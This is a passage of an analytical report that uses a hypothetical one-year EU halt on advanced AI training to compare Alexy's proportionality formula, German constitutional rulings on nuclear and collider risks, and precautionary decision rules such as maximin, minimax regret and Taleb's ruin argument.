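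The exercise helps less with extinction, because the underwriters have no claims history to check their estimates against and could not learn from an extinction they would not survive. Two groups of underwriters might read the same scenario and give probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand. An official could see which steps in the scenario they disagreed about, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give a disputed probability.

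## Extinction in a proportionality test

A cost-benefit analysis of a halt in AI training requires a probability of extinction, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand. Judges who use Robert Alexy's weight formula need only grade the evidence of danger as reliable, plausible or not evidently false. The formula is therefore easy to apply to the halt, but judges must also rate extinction on a scale that Alexy illustrates with tobacco warnings and magazine insults.

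### The halt in the weight formula

The following calculation and its grades are this report's own. The protection of life is the numerator and developers' freedom to do business is the denominator. Alexy's fraction reverses them, so here the halt passes if the result is at least 1 and fails otherwise.

Extinction is a serious loss (4), and life has the highest abstract weight (4). Developers would also bear a serious burden (4) from a year without their most important work, but the freedom to do business has a lower abstract weight (2). That burden is certain (1), so the weight on their side is 4 × 2 × 1 = 8.

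| Evidence that the halt prevents extinction | Protection of life | Protection ÷ freedom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 4 ÷ 8 = 1/2 | Fails |
| Plausible | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | Tie, so the legislature may choose |
| Reliable | 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 | 16 ÷ 8 = 2 | Passes |

On the weakest evidence the halt is disproportionate, even though it might save everyone.

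Changing a single grade can change this result. Because the halt lasts only a year and covers only the largest training runs, a judge might call the burden moderate. The developers' side would then score 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, and the halt would tie even on the weakest evidence. Petersen's alternative numbers (1, 10 and 15) make the halt harder to justify. With a serious burden and plausible evidence, they give 112.5 for protection and 150 for freedom, so the halt fails, whereas Alexy's numbers produce a tie.

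### Where the scale stops

Suppose the same halt would prevent a chemical plant accident that would kill 500 people. That is also a serious loss of life, so a judge could give it the same grades in every row of the table. If the evidence were reliable, the halt would pass.

In a cost-benefit analysis, 500 deaths at 4 million euros each are a loss of 2 billion euros. Spending 100 billion euros to prevent them would fail the test even if the accident were certain. The extinction of the EU's population is a loss 900,000 times as large, but both losses receive the formula's maximum score of 4.

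The obvious remedy is a finer scale. In Alexy's nine-grade version, with values from 1 to 256, a judge could give extinction the top value and the accident 64, the lowest of the three serious grades. If the burden on developers is also 64 and the other factors stay the same, a halt based on the weakest evidence passes if it prevents extinction (256 against 128) but fails if it prevents the accident (64 against 128).

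This is a real improvement, but the scale is still too short. Going from 500 deaths to 8.2 billion takes about 24 doublings, and the nine-grade scale has room for eight. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would probably share the top grade with extinction. Dividing every grade into three once more would give 27 grades, enough to cover the 24 doublings. Alexy rejects this further division because judges have to justify a grade and nobody could understand one such as "seriously slightly moderate".

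If the ceiling were removed and the value for severity rose in step with the number of deaths, extinction would score about 16 million times as much as the accident, while the weakest evidence would still count for a quarter. Any claim about extinction that was not evidently false, even the claim that a mobile phone mast slightly raises the risk, would then outweigh every burden. To prevent this, judges would have to let the reliability values fall as far as the severity values rise, to one in a million and below. Those values would in effect be probabilities, and the judges would be calculating an expected loss, as an economist does. So although the ceiling keeps the severity value from reflecting the full size of a catastrophe, it also stops tiny chances of enormous losses from deciding every case.

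Alexy also claims that the weight of a right grows disproportionately as the interference with it becomes more severe. In his view, publicly calling a paraplegic man a "cripple" was so severe an interference that hardly any reason could justify it, because it attacked the man's dignity. Extinction might be so severe that almost no burden could outweigh preventing it.

But this growth concerns the severity of the harm to a person's right. A person loses her life whether she dies in the chemical accident or along with the rest of humanity, so the severity of her loss does not reflect the number of victims. If a judge did treat extinction as nearly impossible to outweigh, the quality of the evidence would hardly matter, and the problem of the phone mast would return.

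A defender of the halt could argue instead that life is the precondition of all other rights, since people must be alive to trade, publish or worship. Life already has the highest abstract weight, but a judge might also count the other rights that people would lose. Alexy notes that a conflict between more than two principles needs a more elaborate formula, but simple addition gives an idea of the effect. Extinction would also end the developers' own business freedom. On the weakest evidence, that loss adds 4 × 2 × 1/4 = 2 to the total for protection, raising it from 4 to 6. One more right of the same weight would raise it to 8 and produce a tie. A judge who kept adding rights in this way could justify almost any measure.

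The victims of the chemical accident would also lose all their rights, so adding up the rights lost does not distinguish extinction from the accident. Extinction differs because it would leave nobody to hold rights and no legal order to protect them. That is a strong reason to put survival above every other aim once the danger is established. But it is not evidence of the danger, and the halt failed in the first row of the table because the evidence was weak.

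Alexy's formula also has no rule for how to count the probability of a harm, which matters for rare disasters. It grades how well the facts support an estimate, but an estimate can be well supported even when the harm is very unlikely. Suppose engineers have excellent evidence that a certain type of reactor will melt down once in a million years. The formula allows a judge to give this estimate the full value of 1 because it is reliable, and the remote risk would then weigh as much as a certain disaster. It also allows her to grade the loss as light because a meltdown is so unlikely.

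### Certainty, precaution and the duty to protect life

Alexy's second law, the epistemic law of balancing, requires greater certainty about the facts that justify an interference with a right when the interference is heavier. The precautionary principle allows a regulator to act against a serious danger without certainty. A measure that could prevent extinction will probably be burdensome and the evidence for it will probably be incomplete, so the two rules conflict in such cases.

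Part of the conflict disappears if one rearranges the formula to find how reliable the evidence must be. With *i* for the developers' freedom and *j* for the protection of life, the halt stands if

*R*ⱼ ≥ (*I*ᵢ × *W*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ) ÷ (*I*ⱼ × *W*ⱼ).

The required reliability rises with the burden, which is Alexy's second law, and falls as the danger grows, which is the idea behind precaution. The break-even probability, a measure's cost divided by the loss it might prevent, has the same structure. For the halt, the required reliability is 8 ÷ 16 = 1/2, so plausible evidence is enough. If developers only had to publish a warning, a light burden, the required reliability would be 2 ÷ 16 = 1/8, and even the weakest evidence would be enough.

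Weak precaution fits this arrangement well. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out incomplete proof as a reason for delay, and in the formula incomplete proof only reduces the weight of a danger. The remaining conflict arises because the formula caps a danger's score at 16. Justifying a serious burden on business freedom therefore always takes at least plausible evidence, whether 500 lives or 8 billion are at stake. By contrast, an economist's break-even probability keeps falling as the number of lives at stake grows. David Duarte's version of balancing is stricter still. It compares certainty with the burden alone, so even a danger to all humanity would not lower the standard of evidence.

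Under strong precaution, developers must show that their training runs are safe, and a court will treat the danger as established until they do. The reliability value then rises from 1/4 to 1, and the halt passes by 16 to 8. Moving the burden of proof can therefore affect the result as much as regrading a loss from light to serious.

The state's duty to protect life may not resolve the conflict, because it could require a government to justify both action and inaction. If a state interferes with the right to life by permitting dangerous training, the second law applies to the permission as well, and the state needs good evidence that the training is safe.

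The formula doesn't produce this result by itself. Suppose a citizen challenges the government's decision to let training continue. On the weakest evidence, her right to life weighs 4 and the developers' freedom weighs 8, so she loses on the same numbers as the halt did. On plausible evidence, the two sides tie, and the legislature may either halt the training or permit it. The duty gives her a claim she can bring to court, but it helps her win only if judges also lower the standard of evidence or shift the burden of proof.

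German law has long set a lower threshold of probability for very large harms. Marburger (1981) explained that even a remote possibility of damage can count as a legal danger in exceptional cases, because the concept combines the likelihood of harm with its possible extent. Three decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court show how far judges will lower this threshold.

### Kalkar and residual risk

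In December 1972 German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder is a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. A local court rejected his claim, but the higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia worried about the dangers of plutonium. It thought parliament should have written more specific rules for breeders and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

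The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing science and technology. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court found this wording precise enough. It reasoned that fixed safety limits would soon go out of date, whereas an open standard requires officials to keep up with new knowledge. The court called this a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights".

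The judges then dealt with residual risk, the chance of an accident that remains after every required precaution. The authorities could license a reactor even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty, but the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the consequences would be, the lower it had to be. The judges connected probability and severity, as an economist would, but did not multiply the two or set a numerical limit.

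They instead used a standard of practical reason. The state has done enough if an accident is practically impossible according to the best available science and technology. Any remaining uncertainty comes from the limits of human knowledge, and citizens have to accept it as part of living in society, because a state that insisted on removing it could license hardly any technology. Rybski calls this idea controversial but notes that the Court has applied it consistently since.

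Practical reason is a sensible standard for dangers that engineers understand, but it is less reassuring when experts may have overlooked the danger. In the 1930s, for example, any chemist would have said that refrigerants posed no practical threat to the upper atmosphere. The judges partly allowed for this by holding that all organs of the state must try to recognise possible dangers in time, and that parliament may have to reconsider its decision if new developments cast doubt on it.

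The judges declined to decide whether breeder reactors were a good idea. They said that only the future would show whether the technology was useful or harmful, and that parliament and the government bore the responsibility in the meantime. Courts should not substitute their own assessment, they reasoned, because "legal criteria for such decisions do not exist".

The farmer lost in court, but politicians later stopped the plant. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never received an operating licence because the state's governing party wanted to abandon nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991.

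### The collider complaint

The second decision concerned a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create miniature black holes. These might swallow the matter around them and, in the worst case, destroy the Earth within five years. She wanted Germany, one of CERN's twenty member states, to press for limiting the collider's energy to levels that older accelerators had already reached.

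Most physicists thought the experiments were safe. They were not sure that the collider would produce such black holes, and they expected any that appeared to evaporate at once. Even stable black holes seemed harmless, because cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing any damage. Dense stars such as white dwarfs and neutron stars also could not exist if miniature black holes could destroy celestial bodies.

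The administrative courts refused her an interim order. On 18 February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to hear her complaint. It accepted, however, that she did not have to wait for a full trial, because the collider would probably reach the energy she feared before the trial ended, and the loss of her rights would then be irreversible if she was right.

The general rules were also surprisingly favourable to someone who fears extinction. The greater the threat to life, the lower the probability at which the state must protect people. If a scientific project might cause damage on an "apocalyptic" scale, scientific and technical knowledge must practically rule out that outcome. If specialists are discussing a comprehensible way it could happen, or cannot completely rule one out, the state must take suitable precautions and, if it is taking part in the dangerous activity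 itself, stop taking part.

But the woman first had to show that there was a danger. According to a press report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges found that she had offered no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. The Federal Constitutional Court required more than an isolated warning:

- She had to explain a possible connection between the experiments and the disaster, at a level of argument suited to advanced physics.
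- She had to deal with the counterexamples and attempts to refute her theory. A general distrust of physical laws was not enough.
- Her supporting assumptions could not contradict established knowledge. Some of hers, including one about an "atto-quasar", had never appeared in a scientific publication, and nobody had worked out even their outlines.
- Her causal story had to be open to independent checking. She could not prove that the experiment was dangerous by pointing to the disaster she expected it to cause.

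She also had to show that the state had taken no precautions or that its precautions were obviously useless. She could not meet these requirements by demanding that the government disprove her warning.

She had to meet these requirements however large the alleged harm. Otherwise, the judges pointed out, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable disaster. This is a legal answer to the problem of the phone mast. In Alexy's formula, a claim that is not evidently false still keeps a quarter of its weight. Under the collider decision, a claim without a coherent mechanism has no weight, while a credible claim of apocalyptic harm can create a duty to stop. The judges assess the strength of the claim at the outset and do not then trade it against the project's economic value.

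The judges also distinguished the case from Kalkar. In Kalkar, everyone agreed that a reactor contains deadly radioactive material, and the dispute was whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the dispute was whether there was any danger. Even the scientists who sided with the complainant claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most of their colleagues thought those premises were impossible.

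This reasoning is convincing for the collider because cosmic rays and old stars provided evidence that did not depend on the disputed theories. It is harder to apply to a technology with no natural counterpart. The line between a possibility that specialists "cannot completely rule out" and one that is merely hypothetical depends on how much disagreement a government must take seriously. The judges left this assessment to the executive, which had to consider all tenable scientific views and carry out a risk analysis but did not have to follow every view. A court could not settle the scientific controversy itself.

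The German judges asked whether there was a coherent reason to expect any harm and used no numbers, whereas Posner had assigned the disaster a probability when he argued against an American collider. The judges' approach avoids false precision, but it gives officials little help when a warning passes that test and experts disagree about how likely the disaster is.

### The nuclear phase-out

In the third decision, companies objected that the state had been too cautious. A German law of 2002 phased out nuclear power by giving each plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, without setting a closing date. In late 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of twelve years. Three months after the extension became law, a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Parliament then cancelled the extension and set closing dates for every plant.

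The nuclear subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, together with the company that ran the Krümmel plant, complained that the law violated their property rights. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of it. The court held that reducing residual risk was a legitimate aim, even if parliament had merely become less willing to accept that risk. So although citizens must tolerate residual risk while parliament allows nuclear power, parliament does not have to keep allowing it.

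The companies pointed out that reactors across the border would still endanger Germany. The judges replied that the law was suitable because it reduced the risk from plants inside the country. A measure does not have to remove a danger everywhere to pass this step.

The last step was harder, because the cancelled extension amounted to more than 1,804 terawatt-hours of electricity, almost twice what remained of the plants' 2002 allowance. But the companies' interest carried less weight because nuclear plants provide a public service and involve extreme risks and unsolved problems of waste disposal, which give parliament unusually wide freedom to regulate them. The companies had also done nothing to earn the extension, which parliament had granted for political reasons and withdrew only months later.

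Life, health and the natural foundations of life were on the other side of the balance. The companies argued that parliament was being irrational, since Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The judges accepted the factual point but rejected the conclusion. The weight to give an extremely unlikely accident that could do enormous damage depends heavily on political judgement and public acceptance, so an event that changes only people's awareness of the danger may matter. Cutting operation by twelve years was still "a very considerable risk reduction", which clearly outweighed the burden.

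The judges did not discount the catastrophe for its tiny probability, as an economist would, or give it less weight for lack of new evidence, as a strict reading of Alexy's second law might suggest. But they said that public fear alone is not enough to justify a serious interference with rights, and that parliament must have weighty reasons based on risks it can realistically recognise.

The owners won on two points. The first concerned the electricity promised in 2002. The new closing dates would leave Vattenfall and RWE with 81,000 to 88,000 gigawatt-hours of it that they could not produce in their own plants, while their competitors E.ON and EnBW had capacity to spare. Parliament had granted these amounts to compensate for the original phase-out, and companies had relied on them. A change in political attitudes to risk was not enough to justify taking them away.

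The judges also considered how little safety parliament would give up by keeping its promise. The missing electricity equalled about eight and a half years of one plant's production, or roughly 3 percent of the original allocation of about 262 plant-years. Parliament could have avoided the shortfall by arranging the closing dates differently, without delaying the end of nuclear power.

The second point concerned money companies had spent on their plants because of the extension. Between the parliamentary vote on 28 October 2010 and the government's moratorium on 16 March 2011, the companies were entitled to believe that the new policy would last. The law should have provided compensation or some other settlement for investments that became worthless, but the judges did not set an amount.

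Neither point required a reactor to stay open. As in many of the cases Petersen studied, the judges shifted part of the cost and objected to unequal treatment without overruling parliament's view of the danger. They gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found that parliament had still not done so.

### Deference to action and inaction

The same court thus let the state license a breeder reactor, take no action against a collider and close its nuclear industry. The Fukushima accident had not improved the evidence about German plants, but parliament was free to extend their use in 2010 and to decide in 2011 to end it. Deference protects a legislature whether or not it acts against a remote catastrophe.

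This is consistent with the view that elected politicians should decide which remote risks a society accepts. But if judges would uphold either a halt to AI training or a refusal to impose one, neither judgment would be evidence of how dangerous the training is.

The protection is not perfectly equal, because people who challenge action have to prove different things from people who challenge inaction. The nuclear companies could state their losses in gigawatt-hours and list their investments. The woman in Zurich had to give a scientifically respectable account of how the world might end. A citizen who fears a new technology may be unable to give such an account because its developers hold most of the evidence. If she is right about extinction, she also won't be alive to present proof later.

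A state that acts against a danger may owe compensation to companies that relied on the old rules. If it fails to act and an ordinary disaster follows, it may owe compensation to the survivors, but extinction would leave no one to claim it. A government concerned mainly with its legal costs therefore has a reason to wait. That reason was fairly weak in the phase-out case, because the companies received no right to compensation for the cancelled twelve-year extension itself.

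## Precautionary rules for catastrophic harm

German constitutional judges would probably let a legislature either halt or permit the training of advanced AI. To choose well, the legislature needs a rule for cases where the possible harm is enormous and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several such rules, which differ in what triggers them, what they require, and how much weight they give to the cost of a precaution.

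### From expected loss to the worst case

Cass Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle requires officials to take precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. It has a mild form for dangers with known probabilities and a stronger form for deep uncertainty. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is about keeping choices open.

Under the mild form of the precautionary rule, officials act on the expected loss, however small the probability. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of bursting and killing 200,000 people. The expected loss is two deaths a year, the same as at a road junction where two people die every year. Voters will demand repairs to the junction, but the dam may get none.

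A correct expected-value calculation already accounts for a catastrophic risk such as a dam failure. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) still argues for a separate principle because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians also have a motive to delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future. Sunstein would let officials add a margin for knock-on effects, since a city that loses 200,000 people in one night also loses its hospitals and employers.

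Because the cost of the halt is counted in full here, the halt still breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 18,000, or 1 in 36,000 if officials add a margin that doubles the loss used in the calculation.

The strong form uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein called maximin appealing under uncertainty, particularly for extremely bad outcomes. An official who follows it needs no probabilities but ignores everything except each option's worst outcome.

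Sunstein later became more guarded about the maximin rule. In *Maximin* (2020), he wrote that it is generally not a good idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he listed four situations in which it is attractive. Two are fat tails and deep uncertainty. In the other two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also recommend removing the worst case.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) compares an option that brings 10 at best and −5 at worst with one that brings 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, favours the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but silly if it is a minor nuisance. So officials should first find out how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they give up by avoiding it.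 They can often estimate both without any probabilities.

Some rules fall between maximin and indifference to the worst case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested splitting the weight between the worst and best outcomes. In Sunstein's example, this rule favors the cautious option only if the worst case gets more than five-sixths of the weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends rules that give worst cases more weight without considering only them, and bases these rules on a dislike of risk rather than of unknown probabilities. On that view, a regulator could be cautious even about a danger with a well-measured probability.

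Maximin also works poorly when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces several potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and an equal number of very bad but less severe hazards with probabilities of up to 90 percent. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first catastrophic hazard and have nothing left to address a disaster that is almost certain.

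Some economists think the problem of unknown probabilities does not arise. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal those probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this does not mean the dogs know the odds. He asks on what basis anyone could choose among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

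He accepts that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of probabilities. A range is often enough for a break-even analysis, he concedes, but it is not enough to assess the halt because the experts' estimates lie on both sides of the break-even point.

Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He also writes that decision theory cannot specify the judgement officials must make in the hardest cases. His principle therefore permits the halt, but an official who rejected the halt would not clearly have violated the principle.

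### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when maximin is right. He begins with a choice between option A, where you either receive $100 or get shot, and option B, where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the probabilities would take B, as maximin recommends.

His rule, which he published in 2006, applies maximin only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out roughly as follows:

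- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care relatively little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

All the conditions except the requirement of realism come from John Rawls, who used them to defend his principles of justice. Cost matters only in deciding whether there is little to gain, and it plays no further part once a case meets all four conditions.

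The halt seems to meet the condition about probabilities. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) names runaway AI as an unprecedented event whose likelihood is often difficult or impossible to quantify. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, but the main dispute is whether it is a realistic outcome.

The condition about small gains is the hardest to judge. The halt costs about 222 euros per person in the EU, or a little over half a percent of yearly output. Gardiner thought climate policy met the condition because the costs of stabilising emissions were large but manageable for the world economy. The halt also meets the condition by that standard.

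Health and safety are also at stake. Sunstein objects that ruling out AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in both. A twelve-month halt would mostly postpone such gains, but some patients cannot wait a year, and their families would care a great deal about their deaths. If later medicines led to 25,000 more deaths in the EU, that loss alone would be valued at 100 billion euros, using the running example's value per life.

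A twelve-month halt would sacrifice relatively little, but it guarantees no minimum. Training resumes after a year, developers outside the EU may never stop, and extinction remains possible. A permanent worldwide ban would come closer to a guarantee, but it would also give up everything advanced AI might ever contribute, which is a substantial loss.

The economist Jonathan Aldred avoids this problem by reading the condition as a claim about incommensurability, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain outweighs them. Even very large gains would then count for little beside extinction. This reading would support a permanent ban, as long as the ban did not leave humanity more exposed to another catastrophe, such as a pandemic that advanced AI could have stopped. But it also makes the condition so easy to meet that the condition hardly limits the use of maximin when the worst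 case is extinction.

*There is no core to precaution* doubts that any single formula can capture precaution, and points to navigation, where several precautionary practices work together. A captain in fog may slow down, post a lookout and keep well away from rocks. Nobody can rank these practices as weaker or stronger forms of one rule. This account fits good seamanship, but it gives little help to a parliament that has to vote on whether to halt an activity.

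### How maximin can reject the halt

An official who applies maximin literally will reach a surprising conclusion about the halt. The table shows the loss in trillions of euros and counts only people in the EU.

| Choice | Training is safe anyway | The halt prevents extinction | Extinction follows either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,800.1 |
| No halt | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The worst outcome of the halt is that Europeans pay for it and die anyway. That is slightly worse than dying without having paid, so the halt is the worse choice under maximin.

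The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson noticed the same pattern in an example about a dying lake. Scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it, and everyone expects the chemical to harm animals that drink the water. At worst, adding it would leave a dead lake and sick animals, so maximin favours doing nothing. Hansson accepts this result and considers it the precautionary choice.

Minimax regret, a rival rule, avoids this problem. An official works out how much worse each option would turn out in each scenario than the best available choice. This shortfall is the option's regret in that scenario, and she picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If she halts training needlessly, the regret is 0.1 trillion. If she fails to halt it when halting would have saved everyone, the regret is 1,799.9 trillion. Minimax regret therefore favours the halt, and would favour almost any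 precaution that might prevent extinction.

The result reverses if we add a scenario in which halting causes extinction because less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. The largest regret from halting is then 1,800.1 trillion, while the largest regret from not halting is still 1,799.9 trillion. Under the rule, halting is now the worse option, by a margin of about 0.01 percent. Neither rule can handle a choice in which both options risk catastrophe unless somebody first decides which scenarios to include in the table.

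### Catastrophe on both sides

The best-known objection to precaution, which Sunstein popularized, is that its strong version forbids both acting and not acting. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers weak versions such as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration quite sensible. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Because regulation nearly always creates some possible risk too, this version also forbids the regulation it requires. For example, a ban on nuclear power may lead to more use of coal, and a ban on genetically modified crops may keep cheap food from very poor people.

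According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the precautionary principle reply that hardly anyone holds the version Sunstein attacks. Most formulations require a severe danger, so the small risks of a warning label would not trigger them. The economist Alan Randall adds that the objection works only if acting and not acting are about equally dangerous, which they often are not.

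This answer is good for ordinary pollution but incomplete for a rule about catastrophes, because a precaution against one catastrophe may bring another. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols accounted for this possibility in her Catastrophic Precautionary Principle, which requires appropriate precautionary measures against threats of catastrophe, roughly defined as severe harm to many millions of people. She and Derek Turner had earlier written that existing formulations of the precautionary principle had no common core and seemed plausible only because they were vague, and she proposed this narrower principle as a remedy.

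Her principle depends mainly on the word "appropriate", which excludes any measure that creates a new threat of catastrophe. In a 2012 article, she applied this to plans for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. If a form of this technology could itself cause a catastrophe, governments may not use it as a precaution against climate change, though they may study whether a safer form exists. The principle doesn't require an estimate of probability and sets no fixed limit on cost.

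Under Hartzell-Nichols's principle, the halt is an appropriate response to a credible threat of extinction unless the halt itself creates a similar threat. A loss of 100 billion euros would not meet that exception. The halt might create a similar threat by handing the lead to careless developers, in which case the EU would need a different measure, perhaps a halt that other countries had agreed to join.

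The philosopher Daniel Steel's version comes closest to a procedure that officials could follow. He starts from the requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. That excludes any method that stalls when nobody knows the probabilities, including ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Officials then fill in a sentence of the form "if there is evidence of this strength for a harm of this kind, take this precaution". The result must pass two tests, which Steel together calls proportionality:

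- **Consistency.** The same version of the rule must not also recommend against the precaution because of the precaution's own dangers.
- **Efficiency.** Among the measures that pass the consistency test, officials must choose the least costly.

Officials find a usable precautionary rule by first choosing a safety target, such as avoiding extinction, and then choosing the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the rule consistent.

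Suppose officials first set the standard at "conceivable". Training could conceivably end humanity, but so could the halt, through careless rivals. The rule fails the consistency test, so officials raise the standard to "a scientifically plausible mechanism". If only the danger from training meets that standard, the halt passes. If both dangers meet it, officials can raise the standard again or look for another precaution. If a six-month halt would reach the target for 50 billion euros, efficiency rules out the twelve-month halt.

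Steel's "proportionality" differs from the legal principle. His efficiency test resembles the necessity step, but nothing in his procedure corresponds to proportionality in the strict sense. If the only measure that reached the target cost 5 trillion euros, it would pass unless the poverty it caused was itself a danger of the same kind. Officials can still consider cost earlier, when they choose the target, but Steel's two tests do not determine how.

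Steel also answers the charge of paralysis with historical evidence. Regulators repeatedly acted too slowly on dangers such as asbestos. Steel examined the cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that often no regulation had followed, or only something mild and easy to reverse, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. If regulators have erred far more often by delaying than by overreacting, a rule that favours precaution corrects for that.

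The evidence supports precaution about chemicals and pollution, but it is weaker as a defence of precaution in general. People who die waiting for a useful product are harder to identify than people who die from a harmful one, so a list of known mistakes will miss many deaths caused by delay. Also, none of Steel's examples of supposedly excessive precaution cost anywhere near 100 billion euros.

### A small chance taken every year

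Nassim Taleb, who has written several books on rare events, published a different argument with Rupert Read and three other co-authors in 2014. They start from the problem of gambler's ruin. A gambler can keep playing after losing half his money but not after losing all of it, however good the odds of the next bet. If he takes a small chance of losing everything often enough, he will almost certainly lose everything.

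With a yearly probability *p* of ruin, the probability that ruin occurs within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a harm has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs at least once in 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, even though the danger looks negligible in any single year.

Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only to irreversible harm that can spread through an entire system. They exclude most nuclear power station accidents, which they consider local, but include genetically modified crops, which can spread. Anyone proposing an activity that risks ruin would have to show with near certainty that it is safe. They reject weighing costs against benefits in such cases because no gain can compensate for total and permanent loss.

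They also distrust reassuring models. In a passage Sunstein quotes, they write that a lack of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks", because scientists may have missed the variables that matter.

*What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, published on Read's website, discusses a Philippine Supreme Court decision that relied on the precautionary principle to act against genetically modified crops. The court set the decision aside in 2016 because the field trials at issue had already ended.

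The ruin calculation is correct, but its conclusion depends on the yearly chance of ruin staying the same. The table compares a constant 0.1 percent chance with one that starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century as people learn to manage the danger.

| Period | Constant yearly chance | Chance that halves every century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 years | 63.2% | 13.5% |
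| 5,000 years | 99.3% | 13.5% |

If the danger shrinks fast enough, ruin never becomes nearly certain. Taleb could reply that nobody knows whether the danger is shrinking. For a new technology this is true, and the danger could also be growing.

The ruin argument supports lasting reductions in a danger much more strongly than temporary ones. If the halt removed one year from a thousand, each with a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, the total chance would fall only from 63.23 to 63.19 percent. That small reduction might still be worth 100 billion euros, but an ordinary expected-loss calculation would show that just as well. If researchers used the year to halve the danger in every later year, the total would fall to about 39 percent. Under a strict reading of Taleb's rule, training could not resume until developers had shown that it was safe, so the halt would have no set end date.

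His rule can also lead to ruin because humanity already faces some yearly chance of extinction from pandemics, war and asteroids. If advanced AI would reduce the risk from these causes by more than the risk it adds, giving it up makes eventual ruin more likely. An advocate of the rule therefore has to compare two uncertain risks, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Small differences and imagined disasters

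The philosopher Martin Peterson criticises precautionary rules for making the chance of catastrophe override everything else. Suppose a country can choose between two energy plans. One leaves everyone poor and has a 1.0001 percent chance of catastrophe. The other makes everyone prosperous and has a 1.0002 percent chance. Under a rule that always favours the lower chance of catastrophe, the country must choose the plan that leaves everyone poor. Correcting either estimate by 0.0002 percentage points could reverse that choice.

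In 2006, Peterson claimed to prove that every serious precautionary decision rule conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. He thinks a reasonable person would accept some trade of a tiny extra risk for a large gain. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson 2007) begins with a London drug trial in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill. Peterson thinks a principle has real content only if it gives a precise instruction for each set of facts.

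Randall replies that Peterson's proof assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and at least a rough comparison of their likelihoods. Ordinary risk management works well under those conditions, and precaution is for cases that lack them. This reply answers the formal proof better than it answers the example. Officials often know that one option is slightly more dangerous than another even when they cannot quantify either danger, and a rule that let this slight difference alone decide the choice would still be a bad one.

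Rules with a threshold have a related weakness. Under Gardiner's conditions, a danger that is barely realistic can justify a very large sacrifice, while one that falls just short justifies none. The result of a cost-benefit analysis also changes at the break-even probability, but a small error in estimating the probability does little damage there because expected gains and losses are almost equal. Near a precautionary threshold, the same error can lead to an enormous, needless sacrifice or leave people unprotected from a catastrophe.

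A threshold is hard to avoid, however, because without one any imagined catastrophe would trigger the rule. For example, a claim that mobile phone masts slightly raise the risk of extinction would be enough to close the network. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster explains that defenders of precaution exclude such claims by requiring minimum plausibility, which Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement".

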